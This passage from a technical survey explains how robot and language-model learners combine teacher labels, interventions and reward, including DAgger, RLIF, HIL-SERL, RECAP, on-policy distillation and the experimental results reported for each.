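The teacher saves effort because the learner does the exploring. The bound on exploration is proportional to d²H⁵|A|b⁴/ε⁴, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten features, a horizon of ten steps, ten actions, b = 1 and ε = 0.1, that comes to a trillion steps before constants. The number actually needed may be far lower, but "a few queries" describes only the teacher's share of the work. Amortila and colleagues also prove that a learner limited to polynomial exploration must ask the teacher at least about √d questions in the worst case.

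## Learning from labels and reward together

A learner that copies labels can become competent quickly, but it can't get much better than its teacher. Reward can improve it further, for example by reinforcing a route the teacher never thought of.

However, a learner gets no guidance from reward until it happens to earn some. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that each attempt on a real robot uses time, equipment, energy and often a person's effort, and that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. Welte and Rayyes add that random trial and error can be dangerous. Reward can also be wrong. If a camera system registers a half-closed drawer as closed and rewards the robot, the robot will learn to leave drawers half closed.

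### One objective for marks and practice

The system that Judah and colleagues built for their strategy game alternates between critique and practice. After each round, the learner looks for the policy parameters θ that maximise

```
J(θ) = λ·U(θ) − (1 − λ)·L(θ)
```

U is the policy's expected total reward, estimated from practice, and L is the any-label loss on the teacher's marks. The weight λ ranges from 0, where the learner uses only the marks, to 1, where it uses only practice.

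The learner has to estimate U for policies it has never run, so it reweights the runs it already has. If run j earned a total reward of Rⱼ, then

```
wⱼ = P(run j under the new policy) / P(run j under the policy that produced it)

U  = Σ wⱼ·Rⱼ / Σ wⱼ
```

The probability of a run depends partly on how the environment responds, which the learner doesn't know. But that part is the same in the numerator and denominator of the ratio, so it cancels, and only the two policies' action probabilities remain.

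Suppose the robot chose between left and right at random and recorded one run each way, with rewards of 2 for left and 10 for right. For a new policy that turns right 80% of the time, the left run gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the right run gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The estimate is (0.4 × 2 + 1.6 × 10)/2 = 8.4, which is the new policy's average reward. The method becomes unreliable over long runs because the ratios multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, that run gets a weight of 1,024 and dominates the estimate.

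Earlier work had changed the balance between reward and supervision on a fixed schedule. Judah and colleagues found that the best λ varied widely with the teacher, the task and the quality of the marks. One likely reason is that L is a sum over marked states while U is an average over runs, so at the same λ, a hundred marks have more influence than thirty. Their system therefore tries 11 evenly spaced values of λ from 0 to 1, trains a policy with each, runs each policy several times and keeps the one that scores best. This tends to reduce the influence of misleading marks, because policies that follow them lose battles.

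### What practice added to four teachers' marks

In each battle, five of the learner's units fought five that the game controlled. The score was the number of hit points the winning side had left, negative if the learner lost. Judah and colleagues replayed the marks of four people, the best and worst teacher of the combined system on each of two maps.

| Map | Marks from | Number of marks | Score without practice | Score after 100 practice battles |
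|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | 0 | −230.9 | −79.2 |
| 1 | User 4 | 33 | 160.0 | 161.2 |
| 1 | User 3 | 115 | −96.0 | 92.6 |
| 2 | nobody | 0 | −210.9 | −33.7 |
| 2 | User 1 | 36 | 21.0 | 87.6 |
| 2 | User 2 | 91 | 64.0 | 118.8 |

Learning from reward alone was slow, reaching only −7.4 on the first map and 12.1 on the second after 500 battles. With User 4's 33 marks, the learner did far better before any practice, and practice then added almost nothing. User 3 gave more than three times as many marks, but the learner trained on them lost until it had practised, so the number of marks is a poor guide to how useful they are.

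Without practice, more marks could lower the score. Half of User 3's marks gave a score of −86, and three-quarters gave −130, possibly because some of the additional marks were wrong. The larger set still scored lower after 10 practice battles, but it scored higher after 20, and after 100 it scored 76.8 against the smaller set's −9.0. Practice had undone the harm and let the learner benefit from whatever was good in the additional marks.

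### Ten teachers, two systems

The same article tested whether this advantage holds when people teach the learner live. Ten people each taught two learners on different maps, one that used only marks and one that combined marks with practice. Each person had 30 minutes with the first and 60 with the second, so that both learners would get about the same number of marks even though each practice stage took three to seven minutes.

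| Score | People who reached it with marks only | People who reached it with marks and practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 9 | 8 (printed total: 6) |
| 80 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |

The article's table gives 6 of 10 for the combined system at level 50, but its entries for the two maps are 2 of 4 and 6 of 6, which add up to 8 and match the text. According to the text, more people reached level 100 with marks alone, but the table shows two for each system. Marks alone were therefore ahead by one or two people at most levels. That lead is too small to show that practice did harm, but practice clearly didn't help as it had in the replayed experiments, even with twice the time.

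Judah and colleagues suggest several reasons. Most people gave the marks-only learner nearly twice as many marks as the combined learner, probably because they saw the effect of each one almost at once instead of waiting for practice to finish. After some practice stages the combined learner played badly and seemed to ignore earlier advice, which frustrated people and may have made their later marks worse. This can happen because of how λ is chosen. If a policy with λ near 1 does best in a few test battles, the marks hardly influence what the teacher sees next.

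The practice stages were also short, at ten battles each. In ordinary use, a teacher could leave the learner to practise and come back later, so waiting would probably be less of a drawback than it was in the study.

### Letting the teacher steer the search

Celemin and colleagues combined policy search with corrections from a teacher. Policy search runs a movement several times with random changes to its parameters, scores each run, and shifts the parameters towards the changes that scored well. In the combined method, the teacher can correct any run with COACH, and the corrections replace the random changes for that run. A bad correction produces a low-scoring run, so it has little effect on the next policy.

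In one test, a simulated arm had to pass through a given point 0.3 seconds into a half-second movement. With 50 joints, the combined method cut the initial cost by 95% in about 25 runs, while policy search alone cut it by only 86.9% after 500. With two joints, the combined method took 50 runs to cut the cost by 95%, and policy search alone took 210. But policy search alone overtook the combined method after about 280 runs and ended up cutting the cost by 99.2%, compared with 97.9% for the combined method.

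The corrections were less reliable on the two-joint arm. Teachers corrected the position of the arm's tip, and the software had to work out matching joint angles. With two joints, the nearest solution was sometimes a very different pose, and sometimes there was no solution. More joints make a matching pose easier to find and random search harder, and both effects widen the gap between learning with corrections and learning without them.

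A real robot arm then learned to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Starting from a demonstration, COACH alone succeeded after about 10 attempts, the combined method after 15 and policy search alone after about 60. COACH soon stopped improving because the teachers saw little left to correct once the ball went in. The combined method kept improving until about the 70th attempt and finished best. Without a demonstration, policy search alone needed about 170 attempts. Across the tasks, the combined method learned 4 to 40 times faster than policy search alone, although the ball-and-cup task had only two teachers, one of them an author.

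With a smaller cup, COACH alone came close to the combined method, because an off-centre ball hit the rim and the teachers could see which way to correct it. With the large cup, an off-centre catch looked much like a perfect one, so COACH was limited by the teachers' ability to see the remaining error. A motion-tracking system measured that error for the reward.

The researchers also had to change the reward, which originally scored how close the ball came to the cup's centre on its way down. It gave zero whenever the ball failed to rise above the rim, so a robot starting from scratch would have learned nothing from it. They added a term for the ball's height.

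### Following the teacher only when it pays

A learner can also use reward to decide where to imitate. In 2017, Ashvin Nair and colleagues proposed a filter that applies the imitation loss in a state only if

```
Q(s, teacher's action) > Q(s, learner's action)
```

The learner estimates Q from reward. As it improves, the teacher's action should win the comparison less often, so imitation should fade by itself.

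Bøhn, Moe and Johansen (2019), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance*, found that the filter allowed little imitation at the start, when the learner most needed help, and then settled at 30% to 50% of actions, however good the teacher was. They blame the estimate of Q, which is little better than a guess early in training. A robot also acts many times a second, so one action changes little, and the teacher's and learner's actions score almost equally. The learner also picks actions that score well under its current estimate, errors included, so its own action tends to look better than the teacher's.

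Their remedy is to estimate the left-hand side separately, from records of the teacher's own runs. They tested it on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with handwritten controllers as teachers. On pushing and sliding an object, the learner ended up performing as well with the new filter as with the old one, though it imitated less on sliding, where the teacher succeeded only 21% of the time. On picking up and placing an object, where the teacher never failed, the learner did considerably better with the new filter and imitated much more.

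Bøhn and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the new comparison. One value now assumes that the teacher drives afterwards and the other that the learner does, so a difference between them may come from later actions. For example, only the teacher can drive Ross and Bagnell's narrow road. The filter compares the teacher's value of −10 there with the learner's −30 on the long road, so it selects the turn onto the narrow road for copying, and that turn leads the learner to a fall. The reward term discourages the turn, but the labels no longer help.

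A simpler approach is to begin with labels and move to reward later. Bøhn and colleagues tried this with an imitation weight that faded to zero over 500,000 steps. Their agent generally learned fastest at first, but on the sliding task only one of five runs found a policy with any success, because the agent had copied a poor teacher indiscriminately and the schedule couldn't adapt. *EXPO-FT* (2026) bases the switch on performance instead. A robot learns from demonstrations until it succeeds about 40% of the time, then starts reinforcement learning with a person available to correct it.

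### Learning from the interruption

All these methods assume that the teacher's actions are worth copying at least sometimes. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) consider a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A learner that copies the driver will brake at the last moment, when it should have avoided the situation. The driver was still right to step in, and people can often recognise a mistake that they couldn't correct well.

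RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) learns from when the teacher intervenes, rather than copying what the teacher does next. The step before each intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on all the recorded steps, including the teacher's, and learns to avoid interventions. The designer doesn't have to write a reward for the task.

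The penalty also lowers the value of the actions that start a mistake, which HG-DAgger's labels miss. At γ = 0.99, an intervention ten steps ahead lowers the robot's current return by about 0.9. Since no reward is positive, the robot can't gain reward by going in circles. But it could get the maximum return of 0 by standing still, unless the teacher treats this as a mistake and intervenes.

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated teachers. Each teacher used one policy to supply corrections and a separate value function to determine when to intervene, usually when the estimated value of the teacher's action was clearly higher than that of the learner's. In the table, pen scores are success rates, and a score of 100 in the other two tasks means performance equal to a reference expert's.

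| Task | Teacher's level | RLIF | RLIF, interventions at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| Turning a pen | 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walking | 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Walking | 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

RLIF's lead was largest with weak teachers. With an excellent teacher, copying the teacher's actions could do just as well. HG-DAgger, which learns by copying, scored 112.7 on the walking task when the best teacher took over at random for about 85% of the steps.

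The weak teachers could barely walk, though, but their interventions were well timed because they were guided by a near-perfect walker's value function. When Luo and colleagues gave the level 20 teacher a value function from a level 60 walker instead, RLIF's score fell from 102.9 to 66.8, and with one from a level 10 walker it fell to 33.6. The teacher therefore still limits RLIF's performance, but the limit depends on how well the teacher can judge rather than how well it can act.

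Part of RLIF's lead may also come from the starting data. Every learner began with 10 or 50 runs by an expert, which RLIF stored with a reward of zero. RLIF therefore penalized the learner's mistakes but not the expert's actions. HG-DAgger had the same runs but mixed them with the weak teacher's labels. Cloning the runs alone scored 44 to 65, so the expert data can't account for all of RLIF's success.

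Luo and colleagues also argue that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger in theory. Their limits on how far each method can fall short of the best policy are

```
DAgger   teacher's shortfall                                        + δε/(1−γ)
RLIF     smaller of the teacher's shortfall and the judge's shortfall + δε/(1−γ)
```

Here the judge is the policy behind the value function, and δ is how much worse an action has to be before the teacher steps in. The first term can only favour RLIF. But ε is the rate of disagreement with the teacher for DAgger, while for RLIF it is the larger of that rate and the rate of disagreement with the judge. RLIF's limit can therefore be higher. Either way, comparing upper limits wouldn't establish which method does better.

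The method also worked with a person intervening. Starting from five poor demonstrations, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds. The cloth task suits RLIF because a person can easily see whether the cloth is unfolded, but a program that recognises this is hard to write. The learner still has to make mistakes on a real robot to learn from them, which Luo and colleagues name as a safety problem for future work.

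### Robots that use corrections and task reward

Some of the same researchers went on to combine corrections with a reward for the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe HIL-SERL, which trains a robot as follows:

1. A person records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images and then supplies the reward.
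2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises while the person watches and takes over when it gets stuck or into trouble.
4. Each training step draws half its data from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from everything that happened during practice.

The robot estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed, and moves its policy towards actions with high values rather than imitating the corrections directly. A clumsy correction can therefore help the robot find actions that succeed, then lose its influence once the robot finds better ones through practice.

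Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning on twelve tasks and subtasks, with 100 trials each. For ten of them, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, with the same number of training runs and a similar number of interventions. The other two were flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. A person can't usefully take over in these, so the imitation method was behaviour cloning, with more demonstrations than HIL-SERL had. HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial, while imitation succeeded in 49.7% on average. The gap was small for clipping a cable in place (100% against 95%) and largest for fitting a timing belt (100% against 2%). Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but the timing belt took 6 hours.

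The robot also became faster, finishing in 5.4 seconds on average compared with 9.6 for imitation, because discounting favours finishing sooner. Imitation doesn't reward speed, so a robot that copies a cautious teacher stays slow.

The comparison matched the teacher's effort, but not the information each learner received. HIL-SERL also had the success classifier and could learn from its own unassisted attempts, which HG-DAgger discards. It therefore shows that reward adds a great deal to corrections. Tests on three of the tasks show the reverse as well:

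| Training | Inserting a memory card | Assembling a car dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HG-DAgger, or cloning for the flip | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reward got nowhere without a person's help. Demonstrations were enough for the flip, but the dashboard needed corrections during practice.

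Luo and colleagues warn against having a person repeatedly take over for long stretches and finish the task for the robot, especially early in training. The robot then overestimates the value of its own actions, presumably because it credits them with the person's successes.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence instead turns reward into labels. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) presents RECAP, a method for training vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain until success. RECAP uses the predictions to estimate each action's advantage. It attaches the text "Advantage: positive" to the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise.

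The robot then uses a supervised loss to train on all the actions, with the text as one of its inputs. When the robot is in use, that text is set to "positive". Bad actions stay in the training data as examples of "negative", so the loss doesn't push their probability down without limit the way a reversed log loss would.

When the robot folded varied laundry and made espresso, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks it completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. These gains come from practice and corrections together, so they don't show how much each contributed. Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections would have been enough, because interventions disrupt the robot's work, vary in quality even when experts give them, and can't improve finer qualities such as overall speed. In their view, corrections mainly fix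 large mistakes and help the robot find behaviour it wouldn't have discovered alone.

RECAP labels every correction "positive", whatever its estimated advantage. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well. *ROVE* (2026) describes a case where they don't, because a humanoid robot's whole body and hands are hard to control remotely. People's interventions are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong, and a robot that copies them learns the same faults. ROVE learns a value function from this mixed data and uses it to decide which behaviour to keep.

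*BEE* (2026) varies how closely a robot must follow human corrections, for tasks in which a few movements need millimetre precision. It learns to predict how a person would correct each proposed movement, and how consistent those corrections are in each direction. The robot has to stay near the corrections where they agree closely, as they might on the sideways position of a plug, but reward can take it further from what the person did where they vary, as they might on the speed of approach. BEE averaged 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods with the same amount of practice data, and it needed the fewest interventions on all three real-robot tasks.

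## Labels and reward in training language-model agents

When the learner is a language model, its teacher is usually a stronger language model, which can label every step of thousands of runs. A program can often assign the reward by checking whether the learner completed its task. Researchers can therefore train the same learner on labels and on reward and compare the results.

### States, actions and reward for a coding agent

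For example, an agent might have to fix a bug in a program. It reads a description of the bug and then works in turns. In each turn it writes some reasoning and a command, such as one that opens a file, and the computer returns the output. The state is the description and all the earlier turns with their output. The action is the next turn. The reward comes only at the end, and is 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't.

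A turn consists of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. Each token can also be treated as an action, with all the text before it as the state. The two descriptions are compatible because the log-probability of a turn is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The usual loss for a labelled turn, −log π(a\*|s), is therefore the sum of the losses for its labelled tokens.

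Since the history includes the learner's own text, a mistake can affect later turns even if it changes nothing in the program. If an agent wrongly decides the bug is in one file, that conclusion stays in its history for the rest of the run. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared learners' and teachers' histories on such tasks and found that they grew further apart as a run went on.

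### DAgger with a coding agent

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* applies DAgger to whole turns. Before each turn, either the teacher or the learner is chosen at random to act, and the teacher labels every state whichever one acts. The probability that the teacher acts is 100% in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three. Each round covers 512 tasks, and the learner trains only on runs that ended with a valid code submission.

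DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover this version because the teacher's share of control never fades towards zero. The learner never takes more than about 40% of the turns, so it also rarely has to deal with a long series of its own mistakes. The teacher's high share is meant to keep a weak learner from filling the data with hopeless states.

The teacher had 30 billion parameters, and the learners had 4 billion and 8 billion. The table gives the percentage of tasks they solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests.

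| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reward only | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Learner starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points with the smaller learner and 3.6 with the larger one, or about 18 and 17 tasks out of 466. Either difference could be partly due to chance, but the methods ranked in the same order at both sizes. This benchmark has long been too easy for frontier models, so the scores are useful for comparing training methods but do not show what coding agents can do.

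The comparison with reward is much weaker evidence because the reward learner trained on 293 tasks, while the others trained on 2,338. It used GRPO, which samples several attempts at each task (eight here) and makes the ones that beat the group's average more likely. If all eight attempts fail, the task provides no training signal. The 293 tasks were of moderate difficulty, which makes a mix of successes and failures more likely, but they still offered far less variety.

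GRPO also had a worse start. The untrained 4B learner submitted a fix in only 52% of runs. GRPO barely changed this rate, whereas all the methods with a teacher raised it to about 98%. Some of the gap between GRPO and these methods may therefore come from learning to finish a task in the expected form. A short period of behaviour cloning before GRPO might have closed that part of the gap.

### Four methods in one formula

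The same paper writes all these methods as ways to maximise the average of

```
w(s,a) · log π(a|s)
```

They differ in where the states come from, who supplies the action, and how much weight w the action gets:

| Method | States | Action | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | teacher's | teacher's | 1 |
| DAgger | mixed | teacher's | 1 |
| Reward-based learning | learner's | learner's | advantage |
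| On-policy distillation | learner's | learner's | log π_T(a\|s) − log π(a\|s) |

Here π_T is the teacher's policy. Cloning and DAgger both use the label update and differ only in the states they train on. On-policy distillation has the form of a reward update, since it adjusts the probability of something the learner did, but the teacher determines the weight, not the task's outcome.

### On-policy distillation, token by token

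In on-policy distillation, the learner writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Each token's weight is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the learner's. If the learner gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the weight is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.6, so training makes the token less likely. If the learner's probability was 0.2 and the teacher's is 0.6, the weight is +1.1. The weight is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Like a reported advantage, the weight goes out of date as the learner improves.

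Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, finds versions of the method in public reports on the training of Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Zhang also points out that a negative weight lowers a token's probability without indicating what should replace it. A human teacher who only says "wrong" doesn't indicate a replacement either. A language model acting as the teacher can provide its probabilities for all the tokens it might have written, so that the learner can match the whole distribution.

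In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Their learner reads a description of a traffic scene and writes the car's positions for the next three seconds. One version learned to match the teacher's full distribution at each token. The other received only an immediate reward for each token it wrote, equal to the weight above. For a coordinate, the full distribution can show that 3 and 4 are both plausible digits and 9 is not, while the reward covers only the digit the learner wrote.

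The learner with full distributions had an average position error of 0.373 metres, close to the teacher's 0.355, and collided in 0.138% of cases. The reward version had an error of 0.579 metres and collided in 0.363%. Half of the first learner's training sequences were correct answers from the dataset, while the reward version trained only on sequences it generated itself. The extra data may account for part of the gap, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe everything except the learning algorithm as identical.

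### When the teacher misjudges the learner's text

The teacher's probabilities are useful only if the teacher can interpret what the learner has written so far. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher mathematics problems, some from the beginning and some with part of the learner's solution already written. The teacher solved 57.8% from the beginning but only 53.7% when continuing from the learner's work.

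Reinforcement learning on complete problems made the teacher better at solving them (61.6%) but hardly better at continuing the learner's unfinished solutions (54.2%). It also made the teacher no better at teaching, since a 1.7-billion-parameter learner reached 39.4% after distillation from it and 40.0% after distillation from the original teacher. The researchers then trained the teacher with reward for continuing the learner's unfinished solutions. This teacher solved fewer problems from the beginning (60.2%) than the one trained on complete problems, but it was better at continuing solutions (56.7%), and its learner reached 41.3%.

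The learner improved more when the teacher could also interrupt it, taking over for short stretches to write part of the solution. It reached 45.4% with the teacher trained on complete problems and 47.7% with the one trained on continuations. The same learner reached 30.8% with GRPO, so even standard distillation did better than reward alone.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats the teacher's probabilities as a hidden reward and finds that distillation makes the learner's existing good answers more frequent without giving it new abilities. Sometimes the hidden reward favours overlong, repetitive answers instead, and the learner produces more of them, although the teacher rarely writes such text. A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. Once a sentence has appeared three times, the teacher gives high probabilities to the tokens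 that repeat it again. The result resembles the robot that circles for praise, but it doesn't require the learner to add up future rewards, because each repeated token earns a high reward by itself.

### Letting the teacher carry on

Distillation also fails to show the learner how to continue after correcting a serious mistake. The teacher may rate a different token higher, but the next token it scores still follows the learner's mistake. Several methods solve this by having the teacher take over from a state the learner has reached.

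Lauffer and colleagues call the resulting runs on-policy expert corrections. The learner starts working on a bug, and at a random point within the first 30 turns the teacher takes over and finishes the run. In one example, the learner spent 29 turns looking for a bug before the teacher found it, fixed it and tested the fix. The learner trains only on the teacher's turns, and only if the final program passes its tests. This filtering is possible because the run has an outcome to test, which a label on a single turn in standard DAgger does not. However, the teacher's later turns come from states shaped by its own actions rather than the learner's, so DAgger's guarantee no longer applies.

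This method improved on behaviour cloning by a relative 14% for a 7B learner and 13% for a 32B one. The 32B learner solved 40.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers measured 36.4% for an earlier model of the same size, but its developers had reported 40.2%, so whether the 32B learner did better depends on which measurement is right.

Some runs passed the tests but were poor training examples because the learner spent long stretches reading one file after another, and Lauffer and colleagues had to filter these runs out. Training on the learner's own successful runs could even make it considerably worse. A reward for the whole run applies to the wasted turns as well as the useful ones.

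*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) examines how long the teacher should continue. On a question-answering task with web-style search, two teacher turns worked as well as letting the teacher finish and cost 14% less. On command-line tasks, three turns worked about as well as a complete continuation. The learner trained with three-turn continuations scored 5.4 points higher than the best learner trained only on full demonstrations, at 83% lower teacher cost. Keeping only successful continuations did not clearly improve accuracy.

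The paper also compares continuations with the alternatives by how much computing each used. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, a learner that began at 71.5% in unfamiliar rooms reached 77.2% with three-turn continuations. On-policy distillation reached 72.9% at best, with almost 15 times as much computing. On the question-answering task, single-turn continuations brought the learner to 50.4%, and two reward-based methods needed about 4.5 and 5.6 times as much computing to pass that score. Since both did pass it, the result shows that continuations reached that score with less computing, but not that they lead to a higher final score.

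### Fresh continuations

In that study and in Lauffer and colleagues' work, the teacher continued episodes begun by an early version of the learner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, collect new continuations throughout training. In their method, OLIVE, the current learner acts for five or ten turns, the teacher continues for up to five, and the learner trains on the teacher's turns whether or not the episode succeeds. The table gives success rates in five text-based environments for a 1.7B learner with a 32B teacher.

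| Environment | Learner before training | On-policy distillation | OLIVE | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 19.4% | 22.3% | 40.0% | 52.1% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 15.6% |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 23.0% | 29.5% | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| BabyAI (following instructions) | 38.3% | 43.1% | 67.5% | 83.3% |
| SearchQA (finding answers) | 30.5% | 29.6% | 39.1% | 55.1% |

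The problem of weak early attempts is clearest in ScienceWorld. The learner almost never succeeded there, so in distillation the teacher scored mostly failed runs. With OLIVE, the teacher could show the learner how to recover from its mistakes. Training on reward alone would also have had few successes to reinforce, although Wang and colleagues did not test it. OLIVE did not reach the teacher's level in any environment, and a version of distillation with extra guidance from the teacher did slightly better than OLIVE on BabyAI, at 67.8%.

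OLIVE needs only the teacher's text, so it also works with commercial models that don't provide their probabilities. With GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher on ScienceWorld, behaviour cloning was ahead for the first two passes through the training tasks and then stopped improving, while OLIVE kept improving and was 13% ahead after five passes. Cloning had only one recorded run per task, so some of OLIVE's advantage may come from its more varied examples.

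### Turning feedback into labels

Often no stronger teacher is available, but the feedback contains more than a single pass or fail. A failed program produces error messages, and a mathematics problem may come with a solution. A copy of the learner that reads this feedback can act as the learner's teacher, as in self-distillation from a solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) shows that the usual distillation loss can make the learner worse here, even if the teacher is better on average.

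Their argument uses a choice between three answers with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose the probabilities are:

| | Excellent (1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.400 |
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.605 |

The distillation weights are +1.8 for the excellent answer, −4.1 for the mediocre one and +0.3 for the bad one. An idealised small update changes each answer's probability in proportion to both its current size and the answer's weight relative to the average. Since the learner gives the bad answer three times the probability of the excellent one, about 65% of the probability lost by the mediocre answer goes to the bad answer and 35% to the excellent one. The average reward on that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.35, so the learner gets worse.

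The proposed method, DistIL, instead minimises −log π(a|s) averaged over the teacher's choices, in states that the learner has reached. This is DAgger's loss with a distribution in place of a single label. The same small step now moves each probability straight towards the teacher's. The excellent answer's probability rises by 0.50 times the step size, the bad one's rises by 0.09 times, and the average reward rises. Both losses are lowest when the learner matches the teacher, but they change the probabilities differently during training. This difference matters if training stops early or the learner can't match the teacher exactly.

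DistIL also has a term that makes a token less likely if it leads to states where the learner's loss is high, even if the teacher's label at the time did not count against that token. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which a learner ends with an average reward of 1/3 without this term and 2/5 with it. The term is risky because it favours states in which the teacher is easy to predict. The driver who goes over a cliff would score well on it, because every label after that is "straight on".

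The science experiments are an unusually fair comparison of labels and reward, because both learners received only a pass or fail for each answer. GRPO used that result as reward, while DistIL used it to produce labels for each token by showing the learner's own successful answers to the copy that acted as teacher. After five hours of training, an 8B learner averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with an earlier distillation method and 71.1% with the better of two versions of GRPO. DistIL led GRPO by the most in physics (80.8% against 72.7%), while GRPO was slightly ahead in materials science (77.1% against 76.2%).

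On 738 very hard mathematics problems, GRPO learned nothing because the learner never found a correct answer to reinforce. DistIL could use the reference solutions and improved most of the test scores. GRPO had no way to use those solutions, so DistIL's advantage came as much from the extra information as from its method.

### Passing the teacher

Training a learner to match its teacher stops being useful when the learner is already better than the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 7B learner that scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Distillation from a smaller teacher that scored 51.3% lowered the learner's score to about 50%.

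The small teacher still had something to offer, because it had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% through reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues therefore trained the learner on how the teacher's probabilities had changed:

```
r(s,a) = log π_after(a|s) − log π_before(a|s)
```

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the teacher's probability of checking a result from 0.1 to 0.3, and the learner already checks with probability 0.5. Ordinary distillation gives checking a weight of log(0.3/0.5) = −0.5, which discourages it. Using the change in the teacher's log-probability as the weight instead gives log(0.3/0.1) = +1.1, which encourages checking.

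Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy has a known best solution, in which each answer's probability grows with the exponential of its reward. The change in an answer's log-probability from the starting policy therefore equals the original reward, apart from a scale factor and a constant for each problem. The 7B learner rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, and a 4B learner that was already far above the teacher rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. A 1.7B learner rose from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight chips. These gains came originally from reward for correct answers, although the larger learners never received that reward.

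Learners can also overtake a teacher during ordinary distillation. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) describes small agents that started well below their teacher, passed it, and then lost much of their lead as training continued. Early on, the teacher mostly corrected the agents' bad decisions, but later it increasingly discouraged decisions that had worked, because the teacher would have chosen differently.

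The paper's remedy uses reward to protect those decisions. If an action belongs to a successful run and the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the learner does, the method drops the distillation loss for that action and discourages its probability from falling too low. The learner still follows the teacher on all other actions. The method needs only a pass or fail for each run, but it also protects poor actions that were part of a successful run.

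*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) also combines the teacher's probabilities with reward for the outcome, and warns that unconditional imitation can become unreliable when teacher and learner come from different model families. *ATOD* (2026) addresses a related problem in long runs, where the learner can agree closely with the teacher in late turns without having learned the task. It gives each turn a weight of 1 − (1 − d)(1 − h), where d is the disagreement with the teacher and h is the learner's uncertainty, both scaled between 0 and 1. A turn with little disagreement (d = 0.1) but high uncertainty (h = 0.8) still gets a weight of 0.82, so the teacher's advice on that turn still affects training.
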